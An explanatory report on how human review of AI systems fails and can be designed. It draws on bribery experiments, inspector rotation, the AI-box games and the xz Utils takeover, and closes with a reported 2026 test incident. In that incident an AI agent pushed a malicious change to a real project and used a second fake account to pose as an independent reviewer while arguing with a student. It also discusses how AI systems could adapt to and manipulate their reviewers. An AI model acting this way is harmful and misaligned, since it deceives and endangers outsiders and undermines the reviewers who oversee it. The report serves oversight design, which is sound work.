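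Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, gave several reasons in 2004 why adding guards at nuclear sites might not make them more secure. Guards may shirk, a single cause can defeat several protections at once, and an extra guard may even be a thief's accomplice. He also worried that people take greater risks when they feel better protected. A company might similarly give an AI system more dangerous permissions because three people now approve its actions.

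Cymek and colleagues describe Sagan's calculation of the effect of shirking, in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three do better than a lone operator, but larger crews eventually do worse. Suppose one person catches 90% of problems, and each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two people together catch 94%, three also catch about 94%, four catch 91% and five catch only 83%. Nobody has measured how quickly effort falls among people who review AI systems, so the best number of reviewers could differ.

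How much a reviewer relies on the other checks may also depend on how good they think those checks are. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the idea that how reliable the rest of the system seems affects a person's motivation. They tested how someone's position in a chain of checks affects routine error-checking. A reviewer who knows that two respected security engineers will see the same request may be tempted to read it quickly. The company could avoid naming the other reviewers and regularly tell each person how many planted faults they missed, which is easy to track under independent sign-off because every verdict is recorded separately.

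### Blind and non-blind second readings

Hospitals face a similar choice when two nurses check a high-risk drug. In a non-blind check, one nurse calculates the dose and the other looks over the calculation. In a blind check, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription and then compares the answers. The non-blind check is quicker, but the second nurse may accept a plausible number without recalculating it.

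In breast-screening programmes that use double reading, two radiologists examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Only some programmes let the second reader see the first reader's opinion. If the readers disagree, the case may go to a third reader or to a discussion. If either reader's suspicion is enough to call a woman back for more tests, the rule works like sign-off in which any reviewer can refuse.

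Suppose two radiologists read the same scans, and each alone misses 20% of cancers. If neither sees the other's findings and their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 4% of cancers. If the second reader instead sees that the first found nothing, and because of this misses half of the cancers the first missed, they both miss 10%. Blind reading would remove this influence, but the readers may still miss the same cancers because of the image. Dense tissue that hides a tumour from one reader is likely to hide it from the other. Similarly, a convincing forgery can fool two reviewers who have never spoken.

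Sign-off can become non-blind by accident. To save work, the company might send a request to a second reviewer only after the first has approved it. If the first reviewer refuses 20% of requests, this saves 100 second judgements a week, but the second reviewer knows that the first approved every request that arrives, even if the form doesn't show the verdict. The company could instead send every request to both reviewers at once, or mix enough refused requests and planted faults into the second reviewer's queue that receiving a request no longer implies the first reviewer approved it.

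Organisations often adopt two-person and independent checks without testing them. In *Check Mate*, a paper on high-hazard industries, Watson and Sides note that people trust these checks despite a lack of evidence for them.

### When two officials share a bribe

The control-room volunteers watched only a machine, whereas experiments on bribery add a person who is actively trying to win approval. These experiments test the "four-eyes principle", a common anti-corruption rule that requires at least two people to approve a decision.

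In the main experiment of *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 people in Munich played a game about money, with instructions that never mentioned corruption. A briber could send an official up to 12 units, which the experimenters tripled. An official who accepted the payment could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost the official 4 units and outsiders 24. Some officials decided alone, while others worked in pairs and both had to agree to accept the payment and return the favour.

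The two officials in each pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still had not agreed after that, the honest choice applied, so either official could block a corrupt deal.

Adding a second official made corruption more common, even though each official had a veto. With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received the full payment, and 42% when they split it. If the two had acted independently, each with the same 25% chance of agreeing, only about 6% would have succeeded.

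Most of the increase came after the first vote on the favour. In the pairs that received the full payment, both officials initially favoured the corrupt choice in 24% of cases, about the same as the success rate with a single official. They disagreed in another 32%, and nearly three quarters of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, compared with just over half when officials split the payment. Officials who initially opposed the deal often gave up a veto they could have used without explanation.

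Their messages help explain why. Schikora sorted 132 statements by content and found that 56% argued for a strategy that would bring in more money over the remaining rounds. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and in most conversations where this came up, someone then argued for continuing the profitable relationship.

Even the first votes were not independent. A rough calculation gives a correlation of about 0.3 for pairs that received the full payment and 0.2 for those that split it. One likely cause is that both members of a pair faced the same offer. According to Schikora's statistical model, a payment of 2 units succeeded 15% of the time with a single official and 9% with a fully paid pair. A payment of 8 units succeeded 56% of the time with a single official and 72% with a fully paid pair. Pairs were somewhat harder to win over with a weak offer but easier with a strong one. If arguments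 work the same way, discussion among reviewers would help most against the least dangerous systems.

This comparison has limits, because the officials earned more by cooperating with the briber and dealt with the same briber for ten rounds. A reviewer who is paid the same whatever the verdict has less to gain, but may still benefit from approving a request, for instance if refusing would delay a colleague's project or leave the reviewer with hours of extra work. A system could learn to point out such benefits.

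### Silence and discussion

Other experiments suggest that communication is part of the problem. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) summarises a study by Frank and colleagues in China and Germany. Groups of three played the roles of briber and official, and the members of each group could talk but had to agree on a decision. The four-eyes principle again failed to reduce corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch instead required two bribers to agree without talking. This had no effect when people played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The studies also differ in other ways, including which side had to agree, so they can't isolate the effect of talking.

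Horten's own experiment, for a student seminar at the University of Passau, involved 177 people over five rounds, with new groups in each round. A firm could offer a bribe to two officials, and both had to accept it for the deal to go ahead. The two versions of the experiment differed only in whether the officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

| | No communication | 30-second chat |
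|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Pairs that made the same choice | 50% | 79% |
| Correlation implied by these figures | 0 | about 0.56 |

The silent officials' joint acceptance rate matched the formula for independent mistakes exactly, since 0.5² is 25%. A short conversation barely changed how willing individuals were to accept, but it made their choices more correlated, which accounted for almost all of the increase in joint acceptance.

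The experiment was modest. Participants received snacks instead of the sums in the game, and for the harm to society, the experimenter tore up a sheet of paper for each successful bribe. Horten also treated repeated decisions by the same people as separate observations in the significance tests, which can make a result look more certain than it is. No official decided alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether two silent officials are better than one. An official with sole responsibility for the outcome might have been stricter.

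Still, the result fits how sign-off works. When every reviewer must approve, any disagreement means refusal. If reviewers talk only after they disagree, as Schikora's officials did, the conversation can change the outcome only from refusal to approval. That may help sound requests, since the reviewer who refused may have misunderstood something. But it also means that once a system has persuaded one reviewer, that reviewer can persuade the other without further contact from the system.

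A company could keep some of the benefit of discussion by recording the first verdicts and sending disagreements to someone who hasn't heard from either reviewer. A reviewer who finds a specific fault, such as a forged log, could send the evidence to a supervisor instead of negotiating with the colleague who approved. Neither arrangement helps much if the reviewers discuss the request before they vote.

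Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* includes the four-eyes principle among standard measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. The bribery experiments support that criticism when the approvers can talk and share the gains. They are much weaker evidence against a rule that keeps reviewers apart and pays them the same whichever verdict they give.

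### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person requirement for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* lists this among the Act's requirements for particular uses.

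The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, allows the two people to work for different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. It can be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

The rule does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved its start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date is fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on another extension. Systems already in use by then generally must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether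 or not the design changes.

Article 14(5) is meant to prevent mistaken identifications, not manipulation of the people who check them. It comes close to independent sign-off because each person must verify the match separately. But the second person may still know the first verdict, and a log can show that two people clicked "confirm" but not how carefully either of them looked. Individual feedback, which removed loafing in the control-room experiments, would require test cases with known answers.

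A more serious weakness may be that the two people's errors are correlated. A system that searches a million faces presents the one most similar to the suspect's. If the suspect isn't in the database, that face belongs to the wrong person who looks most like the suspect. Both people see the same two photographs, so a resemblance strong enough to fool one of them will often fool the other. The second check would be more useful if the second person looked at something the search had not selected for, such as whether the supposed match was in another city at the time.

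## Field studies of rotating inspectors and auditors

A second person adds little protection once both people have grown used to the system they check. Governments and audit regulators have long dealt with this problem by rotating inspectors and auditors, and their records are the best available evidence on what rotation achieves, though none of this research involves AI. Restaurant and factory managers want to pass their inspections and can learn what a regular inspector looks for, much as an AI system can learn about a reviewer. Inspectors write down what they find, so researchers can compare thousands of first visits with thousands of return visits.

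### Restaurant inspections in Florida

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) analysed Florida's restaurant inspections from 2003 to 2010. Their main sample covers 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 inspectors. The visits were unannounced and about six months apart on average, and inspectors checked each restaurant against a list of 55 items. On roughly one visit in four, the inspector had never been to that restaurant before. These new inspectors reported 27% more violations than returning ones.

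| Type of violation | Found per visit by returning inspectors | Found per visit by new inspectors | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.47 | 2.01 | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factor | 2.36 | 3.05 | 29% | 14.6% |
| Non-critical | 3.54 | 4.31 | 22% | 12.7% |

The last column compares a new inspector's visit with the previous inspector's second visit, adjusting for differences between restaurants, inspectors and dates. Most of the drop comes on an inspector's second visit, when they report about 0.29 fewer critical violations than on their first. On the third visit they report only about 0.01 fewer than on the second. The number jumps again when another new inspector arrives, which is hard to explain if the restaurant had simply become cleaner.

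Jin and Lee considered whether the agency was sending new inspectors to the dirtiest restaurants. The agency mostly assigns inspectors to areas near their homes, and a restaurant's previous violations barely predicted whether it would get a new inspector. The gap also remained when they used local retirements and hiring, which no restaurant controls, to predict changes of inspector.

They also ruled out regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect. Only 1.6% of inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate office set the amount. A restaurant therefore had little to gain from a bribe, and one that wanted to offer a bribe had good reason to do so on the first visit. This argument is based on incentives, not a direct test. It is stronger against bribery than against friendliness, since an inspector might be lenient with a pleasant owner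 without being paid.

The value of a new inspector depends on how many violations the inspectors missed, which nobody knows. If returning inspectors catch 70% of violations, a new inspector who finds 13–18% more than they do would reduce the share missed from 30% to about 17–21%. If returning inspectors catch only 30%, the share missed would fall from 70% to about 65–66%.

### Restaurants that adapt and inspectors who stop looking

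Jin and Lee offer two explanations for the gap. One is that restaurants fit their efforts to the inspector they expect. If the usual inspector cares about bathrooms and ignores food temperatures, the restaurant cleans the bathrooms and neglects the fridge, so a new inspector who checks temperatures finds many violations. The other is that inspectors pay less attention on return visits, concentrating on the places where they found problems before instead of looking everywhere as they did the first time.

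Only the first explanation resembles adaptive search. The second would reduce the number of violations found even if restaurants never adapted to their inspectors. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loss of attention among people who oversee AI agents.

To separate adaptation from attention, Jin and Lee estimated how strict each inspector was across all the restaurants they visited. If restaurants adapt to their inspector, a strict inspector who replaces a lenient one should find more violations than the difference in strictness alone would predict. An inspector 65% stricter than the last one found only 1.9% more critical violations than if the restaurant had expected the change. The effect was absent for risk factors and reversed for non-critical violations. Jin and Lee conclude that both causes matter, but they attribute 48% to 67% of the raw gap to attention, and their direct estimate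 of adaptation is far smaller.

The attention figure may include some adaptation, because it is what remains after Jin and Lee account for strictness in three broad categories. A restaurant might learn that its inspector never opens a certain freezer, and the category averages would not show this. As a partial check, they repeated the analysis on four common items separately, and new inspectors still found 4% to 17% more violations. The two causes can also reinforce each other, because a restaurant that expects the inspector to recheck last time's problems can fix those and neglect everything else.

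For the company with 20 reviewers, the two causes need different remedies. If attention falls after a single visit, a cap of ten decisions a week comes too late, and only someone new to the case would look at it afresh. The company could also try to restore attention without changing reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and responding to missed planted errors with a break, a rotation or retraining. None of this limits what a system learns about its reviewer. To limit that, the company would have to erase the system's memory.

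Jin and Lee also simulated two reforms. If inspectors were assigned at random within each district, more than 80% of visits would be first visits, and inspectors would find 11% to 18% more violations. If every inspector were as strict as the strictest one, the increase would be 12 to 17 times as large. A company might therefore gain more from learning why its best reviewer catches so much than from rotating its reviewers, provided that the best reviewer isn't simply refusing more requests of every kind.

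### Experienced auditors who are new to a factory

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers for child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5.

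The effect may be smaller than in Florida because a team counted as returning if even one member had been to the factory before, so many returning teams probably included newcomers. The estimate also accounts separately for a general decline in violations from one audit to the next. By its fourth audit, a factory had about 2.8 fewer violations than at its first, regardless of who audited it. Short and colleagues could not tell whether returning auditors looked less carefully, became friendly with managers or took bribes. Who paid for the audit mattered at least as much as familiarity, since auditors found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid.

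The two studies found opposite patterns for general experience. In Florida, inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections found 18% to 27% more violations than more experienced inspectors. In the factories, audit teams found more violations the longer their most senior member had worked for the auditing firm, although each extra year added less. Concealment could explain the difference. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that auditors learn techniques through experience, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present. An attentive but inexperienced auditor would probably miss child labour hidden in this way.

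The best factory auditor would therefore have years of practice elsewhere and no history with this factory. Similarly, a company that wants such reviewers for an AI system needs people who know how these systems fail but have never dealt with this one. It will soon run out of such people on its own staff, so it could exchange reviewers with another company, though each company would then have to show the other its confidential work.

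### Rotation against bribery

Staff rotation can interrupt the exchange of favours between officials and businesses. The German federal government adopted it as a precaution against corruption, and Abbink, in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), tested the idea in a laboratory. A participant playing a firm could send an official up to nine units of play money, which the experimenters tripled. The official could then choose an option that earned the firm 20 units but cost the official six and the other 16 participants three each. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

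When firms and officials stayed in the same pairs for 30 rounds, firms offered an average of 2.93 units and officials made the harmful decision 43% of the time. When the computer formed new pairs every round, the average offer fell to 1.65 units and harmful decisions fell to 14%. Officials were also less likely to return the favour after receiving a bribe, since they could not count on another from the same firm. The results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment at the same laboratory, so participants were not randomly assigned to fixed or rotating pairs.

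Each firm met only three officials, about ten times each, but the participants did not know how small the groups were and could not recognise one another. Abbink therefore tested rotation combined with unlinkable sessions. This matters for a small review team because, if the firms had seen the officials' names, they might have built a relationship with each of the three.

Firms still learned something under rotation. They offered 1.2 units more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, even though the next official was usually someone else. With fixed pairs, the difference was 3.4 units. Abbink interprets this as firms adjusting to their latest experience, which is a simple form of pooled search.

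Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less likely to favour bribers, but their results differ on whether it discourages people from offering bribes. Bühren's *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (2020) found that bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often when they dealt with strangers. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions.

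An AI system usually has no money to offer a reviewer, but it might do favours, such as finishing the reviewer's own work quickly. Rotation should weaken such exchanges, because the reviewer can't expect the next favour. It protects much less against a forged test log, because forgery doesn't depend on a relationship with the reviewer.

### What auditors lose when they change clients

Financial auditors check a company's accounts, usually in a team led by one partner of an audit firm. US rules require the lead partner, and a second partner who reviews the work, to leave a client after five consecutive years and stay away for five more. Before the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the lead partner could stay for seven years and return after two. European Union law also requires listed companies, banks and insurers to replace the whole audit firm, normally after ten years, though member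 states may allow longer if the company invites competing bids or hires joint auditors. Under the US rule, the firm keeps its files and often much of its team, whereas changing firms can remove nearly everyone who knows the client.

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) examined 3,333 US clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner. Audit quality did not decline as partners approached the five-year limit, and new partners brought little benefit from a fresh look. The main exception was that companies were more likely to announce corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner. The tests could have detected quite small changes in quality, so a small sample probably doesn't explain the result. One possible explanation is that five years is too short for quality to decline much,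 at least in a country where auditors face strict oversight and costly lawsuits.

After a rotation, partners and their teams worked more hours in the first year with the client, and the hours then fell steadily. Gipper and colleagues infer that audit firms spend this extra time to make up for what the new partner doesn't yet know. For large clients, the new partner seems to "shadow" the old one in the year before the handover.

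The clearest evidence that lost knowledge does harm comes from the 431 cases in which a client changed its audit firm. In the first year after the change, the US audit regulator was more likely to find fault with the audit, even though the new firm put in many more hours. Gipper and colleagues think unfamiliarity with the client is a likely cause. But companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, which would make their audits harder for any firm. Some earlier US research, including work by Litt and colleagues, found that audit quality fell even after ordinary partner rotation.

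In China, rotation looks more useful. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), used records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Audits were better in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of partner. A new partner's fresh view could explain the improvement after the change, but not the one before it. The departing partner may be more careful because a successor will soon review the files.

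Differences in law and competition may explain part of the disagreement. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) studied 273 Chinese companies and found that audit quality improved most after rotation in provinces with weak legal institutions and many competing audit firms. It did not improve where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated. Rotation may add little when auditors already have strong reasons to be careful.

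### How far a restaurant can stand in for an AI system

Florida restaurants saw the same inspector only about three or four times before someone else took over. Finding the best approach by trial and error takes about 60 trials of each approach, even when one is clearly best, so the restaurants had to learn mainly from the inspector's written reports. An AI system that sends each of 20 reviewers 25 requests a week gets its fourth decision from the same reviewer on the first day. The small adaptation effect in Florida is therefore weak evidence that an AI system would adapt only a little.

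Restaurants also adapt by doing some of what the inspector wants, so even an owner who cares only about passing ends up with clean bathrooms. An AI system might change only how it describes its work, and a reviewer may have little to check beyond what the system has written, whereas an inspector can open the fridge. Copies of an AI system can also share everything they learn about a reviewer, while separately owned restaurants rarely share what they learn about inspectors.

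Fading attention should carry over better because it depends on the person doing the checking. The size of the effect could still differ greatly, because Florida's inspectors had about six months between visits to the same restaurant, whereas a reviewer may see two similar requests in one morning. Inspectors also found fewer violations as they tired during the day. Jin and Lee estimate that each inspection already completed that day reduced the number found by about 0.24, or 3% of the average.

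A company could separate the two causes more cleanly because it can erase an AI system's memory, which Jin and Lee could not do with restaurant owners. It would plant faulty requests and compare how many familiar and fresh reviewers catch, with and without the system's records of past reactions. If familiar reviewers catch more once those records are gone, the system had been adapting to them. If fresh reviewers still catch more without the records, the remaining difference probably comes from attention or trust.

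### When to replace a reviewer

Familiarity helps a reviewer at first, while fading attention and the system's adaptation do more harm as time passes. Let q(n) be the share of faulty requests that a reviewer catches in month n of working with a system. If each reviewer stays for T months and every successor follows the same pattern, the average catch rate is

Q(T) = [q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T)] / T.

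Keeping the reviewer one more month raises this average only if q(T + 1) is greater than Q(T). If the catch rate rises and then falls, the company should therefore replace the reviewer when next month's expected rate drops below the average of all months so far, including the weak first ones. The catch rates below are invented to show how this works.

| Month | Caught if only attention fades | Average so far | Caught if the system also adapts | Average so far |
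|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60.0% | 60% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 67.5% | 75% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 71.7% | 72% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 78% | 73.3% | 62% | 67.3% |
| 5 | 74% | 73.4% | 50% | 63.8% |
| 6 | 70% | 72.8% | 40% | 59.8% |

If only attention fades, the best time to change reviewers is after five months, two months after the reviewer's peak. If the system also adapts, the best time is after three months. In Florida, inspectors found the most problems on their first visit to a site, so the same rule would send a new inspector every time if travel and training costs were ignored. US audits look more like a job that is expensive to start and in which performance declines slowly, so longer terms make sense.

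Shadowing the previous reviewer makes shorter terms more attractive. If a month of it raised the newcomer's first-month catch rate from 60% to 75%, the best term in the first example would fall from five months to four, and the average catch rate would rise to 77%. The company would pay two people during the overlap, and the newcomer might pick up the old reviewer's blind spots as well as useful knowledge. Florida's inspectors could pick up less from their predecessors, because the previous report consisted mostly of yes-or-no marks.

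The calculation also assumes that each successor starts fresh, which is wrong if the system has found an argument that works on nearly everyone. A company with 20 people must also bring reviewers back. If four people at a time handled every request for five months, each would return after 20 months away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* examines Chinese audit partners who returned to former clients after a break and finds that they tended to treat those clients more favourably. An AI system that kept its old records would also still have what it had learned about a returning reviewer.

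### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

Leading AI companies have recently chosen to let outside evaluators become familiar with them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

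Much of what these evaluators need to know is hard to learn on a short visit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who stays longer can compare one model with the next, learn which logs to trust, and notice when a company stops running a test. The faults that the US regulator found in first-year audits suggest that even skilled outsiders can miss things while they are learning how an organisation works.

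The disadvantage is that the people being evaluated get to know the evaluators. A company's staff can learn which questions a particular evaluator asks and which explanations satisfy them, as a restaurant does with its inspector. The company's models may learn this too, if the evaluators talk to them regularly and the company later trains on those conversations. With only six evaluators, it would be hard to hide who is asking, especially if they publish under their own names. Embedded evaluators usually judge a company's models and safeguards rather than approve individual requests, so successful manipulation would be more likely to produce a reassuring report than a single bad approval. Such a report could do more damage because other people rely on it.

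An evaluator could stay long enough to learn the systems, then hand over to a successor on a date fixed in advance. Before the handover, someone from another organisation who had not worked with the company or its models could examine the same raw records and write a separate judgement. Expecting this review might make the embedded evaluator more careful, as it may have done for the departing audit partners in China.

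## Cases of sustained pressure on a single person

No experiment has put one reviewer under determined pressure for months, and an ethics committee would probably refuse one. The closest evidence comes from a few real cases, which show that a certain kind of manipulation is possible and in what order it unfolded, but not how often it happens. People rarely report a pushy stranger they ignored, and nobody can study an attempt that succeeds unnoticed. Five known attempts in a year could be five out of six or five out of 5,000. Each case also happens only once, so any claim that a particular design would have changed the outcome is an informed guess.

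### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought a confined AI would be safe because its human gatekeeper could always refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat and to pay any gatekeeper who did not let him out. He played Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Before each game, the players agreed only on secrecy and a minimum length of two hours. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards.

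Under those rules, the AI player may lie freely but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a release obtained by a trick does not count. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness, but has to keep talking until the agreed time is up.

Both of the 2002 gatekeepers let the AI out. In a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the other two. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

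In his AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky played only against people who argued for confining an AI behind a human gatekeeper and who said they could not imagine being persuaded to release it. Such people are unusually confident, but they also know the theory and care about the question, so they may take seriously an argument that a company's reviewer would dismiss. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in.

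The secrecy makes the results even harder to interpret. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, because Yudkowsky did not want sceptics to read the winning argument and decide it would not have worked on them. As a result, nobody can check why a gatekeeper gave in. One might have decided, for example, that losing would draw useful attention to the risks of AI. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

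Other people have since played the AI box game. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI, and finds the original rules lacking. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing gatekeeper's account. These reports have the same weakness as Yudkowsky's, because players have more reason to publish a result if it is surprising.

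The rules remove nearly every protection a company might use. One gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult friends, which rules out independent sign-off. The two hours are a minimum, whereas a budget would cap the time. Delay has no effect either, because a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think can be told at once that the week has passed. The games therefore show what a skilled person can sometimes do to a lone, unprotected gatekeeper.

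Budgets, delays and hidden identities would probably have made the AI player's task harder, because they obstruct two things that people who have played the AI advise: studying the particular gatekeeper and keeping up a fast pace. Independent sign-off might have helped more. If the AI player wins 60% of games, three gatekeepers deciding independently would all release the AI about 22% of the time, or more often if the same arguments work on most of them. Yudkowsky suggested versions of the game with a committee of gatekeepers but said he did not have the time to run them.

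### The takeover of xz Utils

Lasse Collin faced much slower pressure than the gatekeepers, who had agreed to an argument that would end the same evening. He was the volunteer who had maintained xz Utils almost alone for more than a decade. It is a free program for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. As far as anyone knows, people carried out the whole operation against him without AI.

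| Date | Event | Design that could have applied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | An account named Jia Tan sends a first small contribution | None, since nothing yet seemed wrong |
| April to June 2022 | Two other accounts complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control | Rotation, so that someone else answered them |
| By March 2023 | Tan can approve changes and publish new versions | Independent sign-off on the promotion |
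| February 2024 | Tan publishes a version with a hidden way into other people's computers | Independent sign-off on the release |
| March 2024 | Andres Freund, an outside engineer, discovers it | None of the five; Freund had no role in reviewing the project |

In spring 2022, in messages still on the project's public mailing list, accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained that contributions waited too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. Ens expressed sympathy and, in the same message, suggested that he hand over part of the work. Tan, meanwhile, was helpful and patient, and by the end of June Collin was describing him as practically a co-maintainer. The Kumar and Ens accounts have no known history outside these exchanges, and both stopped posting afterwards. Many investigators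 suspect that the people behind Tan also ran these accounts, but nobody has proved it.

A per-reviewer budget would have made no difference. The two accounts sent only about ten messages in two months, so a cap of ten a week would never have taken effect. Tan's influence came from useful work, which no sensible maintainer would want to cap. A latency limit could have made matters worse, because the accounts were already complaining about slow replies. Whoever was behind Tan also spent more than two years on the project and could easily have waited longer.

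Hiding Collin's identity was hardly possible in a public project he had run for years. Hiding his circumstances might have helped, since Ens used what Collin said about his health as a reason for him to give up work. A rota of people to answer complaints would have had much the same effect, because no single person would have felt responsible for everything. But xz had no such people, and the accounts exploited that shortage.

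Sign-off is the most promising of the five, though only with an approver from outside the project. By 2023 Tan was a reviewer himself, so if the rule had required approval from both maintainers, he would have supplied one of the two approvals and Collin would again have been the only real check. An outsider might have questioned promoting someone nobody had met. It is less clear that an outsider would have caught the sabotaged release, because its author had hidden the harmful part where reviewers seldom look. Freund found it only because logins on a computer he was using for other tests took about half a second longer than they should have. He published his findings about five weeks after the release, before most stable versions of Linux had adopted it.

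The attackers wanted Collin's position more than his approval of any one change. Companies could face the same problem if an AI system helps choose its reviewers, or becomes so useful at reviewing that a tired team lets it take over. Limits on contact between a system and its reviewers don't control who becomes a reviewer.

### An AI agent with false accounts

In July 2026 an AI agent also used a false account to pressure a software maintainer, but it did so within days and without being instructed to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. After permitted methods failed, the agent wrongly concluded that a real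 open-source project could help it complete the task. It proposed a malicious change to the project, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the change and publicly warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent argued with the student and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second account, also run by the agent, then claimed to have reviewed the change independently and supported it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the first account thanked the second for its verification, and that the effort lasted 34 hours.

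The student did not know he was arguing with an AI, and he told Reuters that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the change. The agent continued anyway until it reached the limit on how much text it could process, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but considers that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on human vigilance.

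The records for this case, unlike most, include the runs without incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Most of those actions did not involve pressure on a reviewer. The figure is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the safeguards were off and faulty instructions in some runs made the task look impossible by permitted means. AISI notes that the agent sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions.

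In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated security challenges based on 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. None of the other six did so in more than 8%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Newer Claude models made the attempt far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment.

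Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When the notes it was working from also said it should not attack, it continued in three of 25 runs. When Mythos 5 held back in the 100 scenarios, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. External obstacles such as access limits therefore seem to matter, at least for a model like this one.

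Several of the designs could have created such obstacles:

- If replies had reached the agent only the next morning, it would have had one or two chances in 34 hours to revise its approach. The student and the maintainer would also have had time to test the code without a stream of counterarguments.
- A rule that the first well-founded refusal is final would have closed the discussion at the student's warning, although the agent could have submitted something similar elsewhere.
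- Hiding the maintainer's identity would have interrupted the agent's preparation, since it researched the project's maintainers and worked out when its target was likely to be online. A public project can rarely hide this.

A budget counted per account would have failed because the agent had more than one account and considered adopting another identity. Counting per agent would not have been enough either. AISI found that one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and reused its accounts.

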